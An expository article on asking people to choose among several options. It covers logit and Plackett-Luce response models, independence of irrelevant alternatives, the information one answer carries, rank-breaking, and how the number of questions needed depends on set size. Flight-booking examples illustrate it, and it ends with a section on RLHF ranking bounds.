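# Asking people to choose among several options: what one answer reveals and how to pick the next question

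## Choice questions and models of how people answer them

Preference elicitation is the practice of asking people questions so that a computer system can act on what they want. A common kind of question shows several options and asks only which one is best. A question with k options is called a k-way choice question, or a pairwise question when there are just two. The options may be products, routes for a robot, or replies from a chatbot. Every question takes time and attention to answer, so researchers study how much one answer reveals and which options are worth showing.

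For example, an assistant that shops for flights can look up fares and timetables, but it does not know how its user weighs a low fare against a comfortable trip. It shows her four flights and asks which is best. Flight A costs $50, stops once and flies overnight. Flight B costs $60, is nonstop and flies overnight. Flight C costs $70, stops once and flies by day. Flight D costs $80, is nonstop and flies by day.

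People leave things out when they write down their priorities. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah et al., 2018) gives the example of Alice, a traveller who dislikes both stops and overnight flights (the four flights above adapt this example, with higher fares). Alice tells her assistant to minimise the fare, sees it choose a flight with a stop, and adds a penalty for stops. The assistant then picks the right flight, so she makes no further changes. She has forgotten about overnight flights because the assistant had never wrongly picked one, and on the next trip it buys her one. A question that makes her compare a cheap overnight flight with a more expensive daytime flight reveals the missing preference.

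*On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) describes the usual procedure as a loop. The system starts with a belief about the person's preferences, then repeatedly asks a question and uses the answer to update that belief. It stops when the remaining uncertainty is small enough or the person accepts one of the options, then recommends the best option under its current belief.

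### Utility and belief

The utility of an option is a number for how much the person values it. In the simplest form, utility is a weighted sum of the option's features:

u(x; w) = w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x lists the option's features and w lists the person's weights on them. Suppose the features are the fare in tens of dollars, the number of stops, and an indicator that is 1 for an overnight flight and 0 otherwise. If Alice would pay 50 dollars to avoid a stop and 30 to avoid a night in the air, her weights are (−1, −5, −3). Flight D then has a utility of −8, and flight A has a utility of −5 − 5 − 3 = −13.

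The assistant knows x but not w. Its belief is a probability distribution P(w) over Alice's possible weights. Because the belief is about weights rather than particular flights, her answer about four flights also changes the assistant's predictions about flights it has never shown her. The linear form is used for convenience, and the theory of Viappiani and Boutilier also covers other utilities, such as those that depend on the distance from some ideal point. They also analyse a version without probabilities, in which the system keeps only the set of weights that the answers have not ruled out and protects the person against the worst case. That version has no natural way to allow for mistaken answers.

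People may not actually have such numbers in mind. Viappiani and Boutilier call the utility view a methodological convenience and concede that people often construct their preferences while deciding. They argue that a system still has to find out what those preferences are, however they arose, and that when it asks for comparisons, people don't have to put numbers on their tastes.

When the person picks option x from the set S on the screen, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

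P(w | x chosen from S) = P(x | S, w) P(w) / Σ P(x | S, w′) P(w′)

The sum runs over every candidate w′ (with continuous weights, it becomes an integral). We already know every term in the formula except P(x | S, w), the probability that a person with weights w would give this answer to this question. A response model is a rule for calculating that probability.

### Three response models

Under the noiseless model, people always pick the option with the highest utility. One answer then eliminates every w under which another option shown has higher utility than the one chosen.

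In the constant-error model, a person sometimes picks an option other than the best by mistake. Each of the other k − 1 options has the same small probability β of being chosen, and the best has probability 1 − (k − 1)β. Here β must be below 1/k, so that the best option is the most likely answer. The probability of a mistake doesn't depend on how bad it is, so a person is as likely to pick a terrible flight as one that is nearly as good as the best.

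The logit model ties the chance of a mistake to its cost:

P(x | S, w) = exp(γ u(x; w)) / Σ exp(γ u(y; w)), summing over all y in S

With two options this is the Bradley-Terry model, and the probability of choosing x over y becomes 1 / (1 + exp(−γ[u(x; w) − u(y; w)])). Viappiani and Boutilier call γ the temperature, which can mislead because γ multiplies the utility in their formula, so a higher value means fewer errors. If two options differ in utility by 1, people choose the better one with probability 0.95 when γ is 3 and 0.99 when γ is 5. If they differ by only 0.01, the choice is close to a coin toss for both values of γ. As γ grows without limit, the logit model approaches the noiseless one.

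The formula uses only differences in utility, so adding the same amount to every option's utility does not change the choice probabilities. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note this for the pairwise case in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Doubling every utility has the same effect as doubling γ, so answers alone cannot distinguish a person with strong preferences from one who makes few mistakes.

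The options can be reward functions instead of things to buy. Mindermann and colleagues have Alice choose among several, each of which is a set of weights that the assistant uses when it shops. They keep the same exponential form but replace utility with the true reward that Alice can expect from the behaviour each function produces.

The choice of response model matters even in a small example. Suppose the assistant thinks its user is equally likely to be any of four kinds of traveller, and she answers that flight D is best. The table gives each kind's utility for the four flights, followed by the probability that she is that kind, given her answer.

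| Possible traveller | A | B | C | D | Noiseless | Constant error (β = 0.05) | Logit (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about the fare | −5 | −6 | −7 | −8 | 0% | 5% | 3.0% |
| Also minds stops | −10 | −6 | −12 | −8 | 0% | 5% | 11.0% |
| Also minds overnight flights | −8 | −9 | −7 | −8 | 0% | 5% | 18.5% |
| Minds both | −13 | −9 | −12 | −8 | 100% | 85% | 67.5% |

To get the last column, we first calculate the probability that each traveller would answer D under the logit formula, which is 0.032, 0.117, 0.197 and 0.718, from top to bottom. We then multiply each by the starting probability of 0.25 and divide by the sum of the four products, 0.266. For the traveller who minds both, that gives 0.1795 / 0.266, or 67.5 percent. The constant-error model gives the other three travellers equal probabilities, but the logit model doesn't, because the traveller who minds only overnight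 flights would lose one unit of utility by picking D, while the one who cares only about the fare would lose three.

The answer also changes the decision. Before the question, flight B had the highest expected utility, −7.5 against −8 for D. After the answer, B's expected utility falls to about −8.6 under the logit model, and the assistant should book D.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

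In the logit model, the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on the screen. This property is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. For any two sets S and T that both contain x and y,

P(x | S) / P(y | S) = P(x | T) / P(y | T)

provided that none of these probabilities is zero. Under the logit model both sides equal exp(γ[u(x) − u(y)]). With γ at 1, Alice is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely to pick D as B, and removing A and C from the list leaves that ratio alone.

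The constant-error model breaks the rule. With β at 0.05, Alice's odds of picking D over B are 19 to 1 (0.95 to 0.05) when those are the only two flights, but 17 to 1 when all four are on the screen. If a fifth flight that she likes better than D is added, the odds drop to even, because B and D are now both mistakes.

IIA is convenient because a system that assumes it can ask only about pairs and still predict choices from larger sets. In a random utility model, people choose whichever option has the highest utility after some random disturbance. According to *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025), the logit is the only such model that satisfies IIA, and pairwise comparisons are enough to learn it. Its predictions for larger sets go wrong when options resemble each other. In the standard example, a commuter is indifferent between driving and taking a red bus. If a blue bus is added that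 is identical except for its paint, IIA requires the chance of driving to fall from one half to one third. Experiments are needed to measure how far people depart from IIA in practice.

Questions with more than two options can also test assumptions that pairwise questions cannot. The idea of utility plus a random disturbance goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who in 1927 gave the disturbance a normal distribution. Giving it a double exponential distribution, also known as the Gumbel distribution, produces exactly the logit model. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proved that other distributions produce the same probabilities for pairwise questions. When people also choose among three options, only the double exponential produces the logit probabilities, at least when the disturbances are independent and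 identically distributed. Pairwise answers alone, however many there are, therefore cannot establish that the logit model is right for larger sets.

### Rankings and other kinds of answer

The logit model extends to full rankings if one treats a ranking as a series of choices. The person picks the best option, then the best of those that remain, and continues until one is left. Multiplying the probabilities of these choices gives the Plackett-Luce model. For a ranking from x₁ (best) to xₖ (worst), writing uⱼ for the utility of xⱼ,

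P(x₁ ≻ x₂ ≻ … ≻ xₖ) = ∏ exp(γuⱼ) / [exp(γuⱼ) + exp(γuⱼ₊₁) + … + exp(γuₖ)], for j = 1 to k − 1

A blog post, *Survey Statistics* (2026), gives the example of a voter who ranks three candidates in the order Other, Left, Right. The ranking counts as two observations, a choice of Other from all three and a choice of Left over Right. With γ at 1, Alice ranks the flights D, B, C, A with probability 0.718 × 0.936 × 0.731, or about 0.49. The model makes the strong assumption that people choose among the remaining options by the same rule, and with the same γ, as they made their first choice.

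A screen with four options can therefore collect quite different data, depending on what it asks for:

- **The best option only.** There are four possible answers. The winner beats each of the k − 1 others, but their order stays unknown. This is the k-way choice question.
- **The best and the worst.** There are twelve possible answers, and only the order of the two middle options stays open. Under Plackett-Luce, the probability of such an answer is the sum over the rankings that fit it. For Alice, "D best, A worst" fits two rankings and has a probability of about 0.52.
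- **A full ranking.** There are 24 possible answers, and nothing about the order stays open.

Instead of naming only the best option or ranking all of them, a person can give a partial ranking by ordering just the top few. Writers sometimes describe all three kinds of answer as comparisons of k options, but evidence about one kind may not apply to another. For example, a finding that rankings of four options are efficient does not show that asking for the best of four is efficient too.

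### Where the format came from

The mathematics began in psychology. Thurstone's theory described how people compare stimuli, and in 1959 R. Duncan Luce approached the same kind of problem differently. He assumed a constraint on choice probabilities, his choice axiom, and derived from it that each option has a positive strength and that the probability of choosing it is proportional to that strength. Setting the strength to exp(γu) gives the logit formula. Economists adopted the model to study choices such as how to travel around a city.

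Market researchers made the format routine. In conjoint analysis, respondents choose among product descriptions that differ in price and other attributes, and the researcher infers what each attribute is worth to them. According to *Logit Models for Sets of Ranked Items*, economists extended the logit model to rankings in 1981, and marketing researchers independently formulated the same model, which they called "exploded logit", in papers from 1978 and 1982.

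AI researchers working on recommender systems borrowed the choice question from conjoint analysis and added the problem of selecting each question based on earlier answers. Researchers in reward learning, where a system infers from human judgments what it should pursue, later adopted the choice question, mostly in pairwise form. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) traces this work from early systems in which people scored an agent's actions to language models from 2019 onward. In between came a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues in which people chose between clips of agents playing Atari games. Most preference training of language models still uses the Bradley-Terry model, but *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) applies choice models from marketing and economics to feedback on more than two responses at a time.

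## What a single answer reveals

When Alice picks flight D from the four on her screen, she compares it with three other flights at once. If she makes no mistake, D has at least as high a utility as each of them. In general, choosing x from a set S of k options gives k − 1 inequalities:

u(x; w) ≥ u(y; w), for each of the other options y in S

With a linear utility, each inequality becomes w · (x − y) ≥ 0. The weights for which w · (x − y) = 0 form a flat boundary, or hyperplane, and the answer rules out all the weights on one side of it. Only the difference x − y enters the formula, so we can't learn how much Alice minds flying overnight from her choice between two overnight flights.

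### Three flights on a map

We can draw the boundaries when there are only two unknowns. Suppose the assistant measures utility in tens of dollars, so that the weight on the fare is −1. Let s be what Alice would pay to avoid a stop, and n what she would pay to avoid a night in the air. Each pair (s, n) is a point on a map, with s on the horizontal axis and n on the vertical axis. Alice is at (5, 3). The assistant knows only that both amounts lie between 0 and 6, and it treats every point in that square as equally likely. The square has an area of 36.

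The assistant shows her flights B, C and D, whose utilities are −6 − n, −7 − s and −8. Three lines cross the map:

- B and D are equally good along the horizontal line n = 2. Above it, D is better.
- C and D are equally good along the vertical line s = 1. To the right of it, D is better.
- B and C are equally good along the diagonal n = s + 1. Above it, C is better.

The lines meet at (1, 2), where all three flights have the same utility. Flight D is best in the rectangle above and to the right of that point, which has an area of 20. B is best in a region of area 11.5 along the bottom, and C is best in a strip of area 4.5 on the left. When Alice picks D, the assistant keeps the rectangle and discards the other two regions, which have a total area of 16.

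The diagonal continues through the rectangle, and the answer does not show which side of it Alice is on. She prefers B to C in 12 of the 20 remaining units and C to B in the other 8. A k-way choice does not reveal the order of the k − 1 losers, so it leaves (k − 1)(k − 2)/2 pairs unsettled, or three of the six pairs when k is 4. Earlier answers or the belief itself may settle some of these.

The same picture holds with more features. With k products there are k(k − 1)/2 possible boundaries, one for each pair, and k − 1 of them define the region for a given answer. Each region is convex, meaning if two sets of weights fit the answer, any average of them fits too. Toubia, Hauser and Simester (2004) used this picture to design market research questions in *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*.

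Some options have no region. Viappiani and Boutilier point out that a set may contain dominated options, which are worse than some other option under every possible weight. A $90 overnight flight with a stop would be dominated, since D is cheaper and better in both other respects. A person who makes no mistakes never picks such an option, so adding it to the screen reveals nothing.

Inequalities can also be redundant. If the assistant adds flight A, with utility −5 − s − n, a choice of D now also implies s + n ≥ 3. But this already follows from the other two inequalities, s ≥ 1 and n ≥ 2, so it removes nothing from the rectangle. Adding flight A still makes the other answers more precise, because A is the best flight in the bottom left corner, where B or C was best before.

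### Counting the pairs

Other kinds of answer settle more pairs. Naming both the best and the worst of k options settles 2k − 3 pairs, because each is compared with k − 1 others and the pair they form is counted twice. With four options, that is five of the six pairs. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) gives this as a reason to use sets of four when people label text. Ranking only the top m options settles m(2k − m − 1)/2 pairs, according to *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019).

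The table compares these answers for four options. The last column gives the most information each kind of answer can carry on average, which the next subsection explains.

| Answer | Pairs settled for any k | Pairs settled when k = 4 | Possible answers | Maximum information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best only | k − 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Best and worst | 2k − 3 | 5 | 12 | 3.58 |
| Best two, in order | 2k − 3 | 5 | 12 | 3.58 |
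| Full ranking | k(k − 1)/2 | 6 | 24 | 4.58 |

Naming the best of k options settles 2/k of the pairs among them, so the share falls as the set grows. With ten options, naming the best settles 9 of 45 pairs, and naming both the best and the worst settles 17.

In *Accurate, Data-Efficient Learning from Noisy, Choice-Based Labels for Inherent Risk Scoring*, Huang and Perez (2018) asked experts on money laundering to pick the most and least risky customers from small sets. These two picks give the full order of three customers, but the second pick is redundant when there are only two. In their simulations, each questionnaire covered the same 188 profiles once. For a given number of questionnaires, the error was largest with sets of two and smallest with sets of four or five.

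### Why k − 1 comparisons are worth less than they seem

A choice among four options compares the chosen option with each of the other three, but it carries less information than three separate pairwise answers can. A bit is the information in an answer that halves a set of equally likely possibilities. A question with k possible answers carries at most log₂ k bits on average, and reaches that limit only if the answers are equally likely and free of error. A four-way choice therefore carries at most 2 bits on average, as much as two pairwise answers that each halve the possibilities.

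The three comparisons overlap because the same option wins all of them. Suppose that all 24 orders of the four flights are equally likely. The chance that D beats A is 1/2. If D beats A, it is more likely to be a good flight, so its chance of beating B rises to 2/3. If it beats both, its chance of beating C is 3/4. These three results provide 1, 0.58 and 0.42 bits of information, for a total of 2 bits, compared with 3 bits from three independent comparisons.

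Each of the four kinds of traveller in the previous section has a different favourite flight, so an error-free choice from the four flights identifies a traveller's kind and gives exactly 2 bits of information. Two pairwise questions also identify her kind. Her choice between B and D shows whether she minds flying overnight, and her choice between C and D shows whether she minds stops. If she picks D both times, asking her to compare D with A adds no information.

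The limit applies to the average over possible answers, so a single surprising answer can exceed it. If someone chose C from B, C and D, one eighth of the area on the map would remain, and the answer would provide 3 bits of information. But the assistant expects that answer only one time in eight, and the question provides 1.37 bits on average, below the limit of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58.

A system can also find the best of k options with k − 1 pairwise questions. It asks about the first two, then compares the winner with the third, and so on. If the answers contain no errors, this reveals at least as much as one k-way choice, because it identifies the same winner and sometimes orders a few of the losers. Suppose the assistant asks Alice to choose between B and D, and then between the winner and C. If she picks D and then C, the assistant learns that B is her last choice, which it would not learn if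 she picked C from all three at once. On the map, the two pairwise questions carry 1.43 bits on average, compared with 1.37 for the three-way question.

The gap is wider with four options. If all 24 orders are equally likely, the three pairwise answers carry 1, 0.92 and 0.81 bits, for a total of 2.73, while a four-way choice carries 2 bits. But the four-way choice takes only one interaction instead of three.

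Pairwise questions can also replace other questions about sets. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) look for statements that no sufficiently large group of voters would block. In their main algorithm, they ask voters for their least favourite statement in a set of k, which gives k − 1 inequalities in the opposite direction from those given by a favourite. They also adapt the algorithm to pairwise questions, which they consider perhaps the easiest for voters, and prove the same guarantees for this version.

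### When the answer may be a mistake

The inequalities are certain to hold only if the person answered without error. If Alice clicks on B by accident, the noiseless update keeps only points with n at or below 2. This discards her true position at (5, 3), and no later answer can restore it. *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* criticises the original polyhedral approach for letting such errors propagate, and proposes a version that allows for them. Under a response model that permits errors, weights that conflict with an answer become less likely but remain possible.

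Errors also reduce the information in an answer. If Y is the answer and H is entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty in bits, the expected information about the weights is

I(w; Y) = H(Y) − average over w of H(Y | w)

The first term is the uncertainty about the answer before the person gives it. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the system knew the person's weights, so it measures the noise. For the four flights and the four equally likely travellers, the result is 2 bits under the noiseless model, 1.15 under the constant-error model with β = 0.05, and 0.77 under the logit model with γ = 1. Under that logit model, the most informative pair is A and D, at 0.50 bits.

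Pallone, Frazier and Henderson (2017), in *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning*, analyse errors that depend only on which option is truly best, as in the constant-error model. They show that the answer then gives exactly as much information about the weights as about which of the options shown is the person's true favourite. A question can reveal at most a fixed number of bits, called the channel capacity, whatever the person answered before.

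The capacity depends on how often people make mistakes with larger sets. With β at 0.05, it is 1.15 bits for four options and 0.71 for two, so two ideal pairwise answers carry more (1.43 bits) than one ideal four-way answer. But this value of β means that people make mistakes 15 percent of the time with four options and only 5 percent with two. If the error rate were 5 percent in both cases, the four-way capacity would be 1.63 bits, more than the two pairwise answers carry together.

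An extra option may even be useless. Pallone and colleagues consider a case where people who like option z best give the same mix of answers as some group of people with other favourites. In the most informative question, z then has no chance of being the favourite, so the question effectively has fewer options. This can happen only with three or more options.

### Breaking a choice into pairs

Rank-breaking replaces an answer with the pairwise comparisons it implies, so that an analyst can use methods designed for pairs. If someone chooses a from {a, b, c}, the answer becomes "a beats b" and "a beats c". The analyst then treats these comparisons as independent, although they are not.

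Suppose the three options have utilities 1, 0 and 0, and γ is 1. Under the logit model, the probability of choosing the first is e/(e + 2) ≈ 0.58. The probability that it beats a given rival in a pairwise question is e/(e + 1) ≈ 0.73, and multiplying the two pairwise probabilities gives about 0.53. The product is too low because both comparisons involve the same random disturbance to the first option's utility, so a disturbance that helps it beat one rival also helps it beat the other. Once it has beaten one rival, its chance of beating the other rises from 0.73 to 0.79.

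Rank-breaking can nevertheless estimate the utilities consistently, meaning that the estimates approach the true values as answers accumulate. By IIA, when either i or j wins, the odds that the winner is i are the same as in a pairwise question. Each winner-against-loser comparison therefore has the correct odds, even though comparisons from the same answer are correlated. *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) derives an error bound for the method that implies consistency.

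This argument fails without IIA. In *Best-item Learning in Random Utility Models with Subset Choices*, Saha and Gopalan (2020) prove only lower bounds on the odds between two options when the disturbances are normal, uniform or exponential. Under the conditions they analyse, these bounds ensure that the better option still wins more often than the worse one, but the odds no longer give the correct size of the difference in utility.

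People's choices can violate even that ordering. *Comparison-Based Choices* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Ugander, 2017) describes an example called the compromise effect. People tend to choose a good product at $15 over an excellent one at $20 when the third option is a mediocre one at $10, but they are more likely to choose the excellent product when the third option is an outstanding one at $25. Rank-breaking turns these answers into contradictory comparisons between the same two products, and no fixed pair of utilities explains the change.

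### Which pairs an analyst can use

Even under the Plackett-Luce model, the analyst's choice of which pairs to extract matters. In *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, Khetan and Oh (2016) explain a rule that Soufiani and colleagues had proved. Each comparison must start from a separator, an option for which the answer shows exactly which options rank above and below it. The analyst must include all the comparisons between the separator and the options below it, and weight them equally.

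The winner of a k-way choice is a separator, so all k − 1 of its comparisons are usable. In a full ranking, every option except the last is a separator, so all the pairs are usable. If a person names the best two of four options in order, both are separators, and all five pairs that the answer settles are usable. Naming the best and the worst of four also settles five pairs, but only the three that involve the winner are usable. The other two, which compare each middle option with the worst, lead to inconsistent estimates.

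A small example shows the bias. Suppose one of four options is twice as strong as each of the others, so it should beat any of them with odds of 2 to 1. In best-and-worst answers that follow the Plackett-Luce model, comparisons with the option chosen as best give those odds. But when either the stronger option or its rival is chosen as worst and the other is in the middle, the stronger option is ahead with odds of 2.5 to 1. Combining all five pairs that the answer reveals gives 2.125 to 1, and collecting more data does not correct this. Including the sixth pair would remove the bias, because the stronger option's odds are only 1.5 to 1 when both options are in the middle, but the answer does not show how the two middle options rank.

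### The effect on stated confidence

Rank-breaking can give consistent estimates and still overstate their certainty, because it counts one answer as k − 1 separate pieces of evidence. When one of the four equally likely travellers chose D, the logit model gave a 67.5 percent probability that she minds both stops and overnight flights. Multiplying the three pairwise probabilities gives 77.8 percent instead.

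Breaking each choice among several options into pairs and treating the pairs as independent makes estimates look more precise than they are, and collecting more answers does not correct this. Suppose k options are equally good, and an analyst uses this method to estimate the utility of one relative to the others, which she knows are equal to each other. The variance she reports is too small by a factor of k/2. With four options, her intervals are too narrow by a factor of about 1.4, so a 95 percent interval contains the true value only about 83 percent of the time.

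One remedy is to keep only the comparison between the winner and one randomly chosen loser, which *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* also analyses. The comparisons are then independent if the answers are, but this discards information. In the example with four equal options, the variance of the estimate is 50 percent higher than with all three pairs. For rankings, *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) uses pairs with no option in common, so a ranking of four options supplies two independent comparisons instead of six correlated ones.

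The analyst can also keep all the pairs and correct the variance by adding up the contributions of all the pairs from each answer and measuring how much these totals vary between answers. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) derive the corrected formula for full rankings in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. Developers of language models often break such rankings into pairs for training. In their analysis, both rank-breaking and the full Plackett-Luce likelihood converge to the true parameters, but the full likelihood has a smaller variance when there are many answers.

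Rank-breaking is most useful when the full likelihood is hard to compute. Khetan and Oh give the example of people who report only which option they rank in position p. Rank-breaking avoids computing the exact probability of such an answer, which is a sum whose number of terms grows like (p − 1)!. The probability of a k-way choice is a single fraction with k terms in the denominator, so an analyst who has only choices can use the logit formula directly. *Ranking Inferences Based on the Top Choice of Multiway Comparisons* (2022) derives the distribution of the resulting estimates when there are many answers. For smaller samples, *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) constructs confidence sets for the options' ranks from the same kind of data.

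## Whether larger questions reduce the number needed

A four-way choice can carry twice as many bits as a pairwise one when people make no mistakes. But people make many mistakes when the options are close, so the system has to ask repeatedly. Theorists have worked out how the number of questions needed in this case depends on k, the number of options in each question.

Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, study a system that must find the best of n options. In each round it shows k of them and learns only which one the person chose. The choices follow the logit model. Errors in different rounds are independent, so repeating a question gives fresh evidence. (This suits a crowd with shared tastes better than a single person, who may simply repeat the same answer.) The system decides when to stop and then names one option. Two numbers set the standard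 it must meet:

- **ε is the tolerance.** The named option must be nearly as good as the best one, meaning that it would beat the best in a pairwise question with a probability above 1/2 − ε.
- **δ is the permitted chance of failure.** The system must name such an option with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

Saha and Gopalan prove that in the worst case the number of questions is of order

(n/ε²) ln(1/δ)

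"Of order" means that the actual number can differ from this expression by a constant factor. The expression does not depend on k, the number of options each question shows. For 100 options, with ε and δ both at 0.05, it equals about 120,000 whether each question shows two options or ten. If people instead name their top m options in order, the expression is divided by m, so naming the top three reduces it to about 40,000.

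The number of questions needed grows with n because the options are unrelated, so an answer about some of them reveals nothing about the rest. Alice's assistant has an easier task because it needs to learn only her weights on a few features.

### Why k cancels

Each question produces one winner, however many options it shows. If 100 options are nearly equal, each wins about ten of 1,000 questions, whether a question shows two options or ten. Larger sets show each option more often, but the option wins a smaller share of the times it appears.

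The same trade-off applies to an algorithm that Saha and Gopalan call Divide-and-Battle. It splits the n options into n/k groups of k, shows each group many times, keeps the most frequent winner from each, and repeats the process with those winners. In a group of k near-equal options, any one option wins only about one round in k, so the algorithm needs on the order of k/ε² rounds per group to tell a good option from a slightly worse one. The n/k groups together therefore need on the order of n/ε² rounds, which doesn't depend on k.

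Divide-and-Battle always shows exactly k options, and its guarantee contains ln(k/δ) instead of ln(1/δ), which makes the bound on the number of questions slightly larger. A second algorithm, which can also show smaller sets, avoids the extra ln k. Saha and Gopalan conjecture that this term is unavoidable for sets of fixed size unless δ is small compared with 1/k. If they are right, a system that must always show large sets could need slightly more questions than one that shows pairs.

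To prove that no algorithm can do better, they compare two situations. In the first, option 1 is slightly better than all the others, which are tied. In the second, one of those others, option a, is better still, and nothing else changes. The system must tell these situations apart because they have different right answers. Only questions that include a can help. Let r be the odds that option 1 beats one of the tied options, so r = (1/2 + ε)/(1/2 − ε). The evidence from one answer is the expected logarithm of how much more probable the answer is in the first situation than in the second (the Kullback-Leibler divergence). For a question that includes a, it is at most

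(1/k)(r − 1/r)²

The factor 1/k appears because option a rarely wins in a large set. But any of the n − 1 tied options could take the place of a, and the system has to rule out all of them. One question provides evidence about at most k of these possibilities, so the factors of k cancel and its total evidence is at most (r − 1/r)². Each of the n − 1 possibilities requires evidence of at least ln(1/(2.4δ)). With 100 options and ε and δ at 0.05, the proof gives a lower bound of about 1,300 questions on average, for any k.

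A ranking of the top m options is not subject to this limit because it consists of m successive choices. Each choice can add about as much evidence as the first, which explains the division by m.

The same result holds for other goals. In *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018), Saha and Gopalan show that ranking all n options nearly correctly takes on the order of (n/ε²) ln(n/δ) choice questions, whatever k is, and m times fewer if people rank their top m. Their *Combinatorial Bandits with Relative Feedback* (2019) penalizes the system for every inferior option it shows. The total penalty, called regret, grows as (n/m) ln T over T questions. When people report only a winner, the paper's algorithm achieves this rate without ever showing more than two options.

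*MNL-Bandit* (2017) considers a shop that chooses up to k of its n products to show each of T customers, who buy one or nothing. Its algorithm's total lost revenue grows as about √(nT), but the paper's lower bound on that loss was only √(nT/k), so larger displays might still have sped up learning. Chen and Wang then ruled this out for k below n/4 by raising the lower bound to √(nT).

The cancellation also occurs outside the logit model. Saha and Gopalan obtain a bound of order (n/(c²ε²)) ln(k/δ) for choice questions under the wider family of random utility models. Here c measures how strongly the odds between two options respond to a difference in their utilities. It depends on the distribution of the random disturbances but not on k.

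### A calculation with equal utilities

Order-of-magnitude results ignore constant factors, but a factor of 1.5 matters to anyone paying for answers. Fisher information gives the constant for the simplest case. It measures how much the answer probabilities change when an unknown quantity changes slightly. With many answers, the variance of a good estimate is inversely proportional to the Fisher information.

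Take the logit model with γ at 1, and let pⱼ be the probability that the person chooses option j. If she chooses i, the logarithm of the probability of her answer is

uᵢ − ln Σ exp(uⱼ)

The derivative with respect to uⱼ is 1 − pⱼ if she chose j and −pⱼ if she chose something else. Its average is zero, and its variance, pⱼ(1 − pⱼ), is the Fisher information about uⱼ. Adding this up over the k options gives

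Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) = 1 − Σ pⱼ²

When the utilities are equal, every pⱼ is 1/k and the total is 1 − 1/k, which is 0.5 for a pair and 0.75 for four options. The total is below 1 for any k and any utilities because Σ pⱼ² is positive.

In a full ranking, the information from the successive choices adds up, and with equal utilities each of these stages is again a choice among equals:

(1 − 1/k) + (1 − 1/(k − 1)) + … + (1 − 1/2) = k − Hₖ

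Hₖ is the k-th harmonic number, 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. For four options it is about 2.08, so a ranking provides about 1.92 units of information, compared with 0.75 for a choice.

These totals determine how many questions are needed. Suppose there are n equal options and the system picks k of them at random for each question. After T questions that each carry information I, the variance of the estimated difference in utility between two options is about 2(n − 1)/(T × I). The table uses this formula to show how many questions it takes to bring the standard error of that difference down to 0.5 when there are 20 options.

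| Options shown | Information per choice | Choices needed | Information per ranking | Rankings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 304 | 0.50 | 304 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 228 | 1.17 | 130 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 203 | 1.92 | 79 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 169 | 7.07 | 21 |

Going from pairs to four-way choices reduces the number of questions needed by a third. Adding more options never reduces it by more than half compared with pairs. This agrees with Saha and Gopalan's result, since a factor of at most two doesn't change the order of magnitude. If people rank the options instead of choosing one, the number of questions keeps falling as the rankings get longer, almost in inverse proportion to their length.

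Even the saving of a third depends on which options are available. In the table, each option's utility is a separate unknown. If utility depends on features instead, the Fisher information a choice gives about their weights is the variance of the chosen option's features. If no option's feature vector is longer than 1, the total variance over all features cannot exceed 1. Two options with opposite feature vectors of length 1 reach that limit if the person is equally likely to choose either. A system that can find such pairs cannot increase the total information by showing more options, unless it also asks for a ranking.

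### Rankings in the theory of RLHF

Most theory of RLHF beyond pairs is about rankings, where a person sees a prompt and k responses and orders all of them. The reward, which serves as the utility, is a weighted sum of d features, and theorists bound the error that remains after T rankings.

The first such bounds became worse as k grew. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Lee, Yi and Oh, 2025) compares three of them. Zhu and colleagues bound how far the responses picked by the trained system fall short of the best ones, and their bound scales as k²√(d/T). *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) and *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) bound the error in predicted rewards, and both bounds scale as k³d/√T. Taken literally, these formulas mean that ranking ten responses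 is worse than making a single comparison.

The growth must come from the analysis, not the feedback. Under the Plackett-Luce model, the order of two responses within a long ranking follows the same probabilities as the answer to a pairwise question about them. A system could therefore discard everything in each ranking except one pair and do exactly as well as if it had asked about that pair. This argument doesn't apply to choice questions, because they leave the order of the options not chosen unknown. Two sources of the growth are visible in the formulas.

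One source is the way the bounds add up errors. The theorem of Mukherjee and colleagues bounds the sum of squared errors over all pairs in a set of k options, with a factor of k⁶. That sum has k(k − 1)/2 terms, so it would grow roughly as k² even if the error for each pair stayed the same. Thekumparampil and colleagues instead sum over all pairs among N options. They cover these pairs with at most 4N²/k² sets of size k and apply the earlier theorem to each set, which reduces the factor of k⁶ to k⁴.

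The other source is that the analysis undercounts the information in a ranking. Zhu and colleagues measure error with an average over all the pairs in a ranking, whereas a sum would count each additional pair as more information. Thekumparampil and colleagues likewise divide the sum over pairs by 2k(k − 1). A ranking of any length then counts as a quarter of one average pair, before a further reduction that allows for unequal utilities. When utilities are equal, a quarter is exactly right for k = 2, but the correct figure for longer rankings is 2(k − Hₖ) times as large, which is 3.8 times for four options and 14 times for ten. In Thekumparampil and colleagues' own simulations, larger k reduced the number of questions needed, contrary to what their bound suggests.

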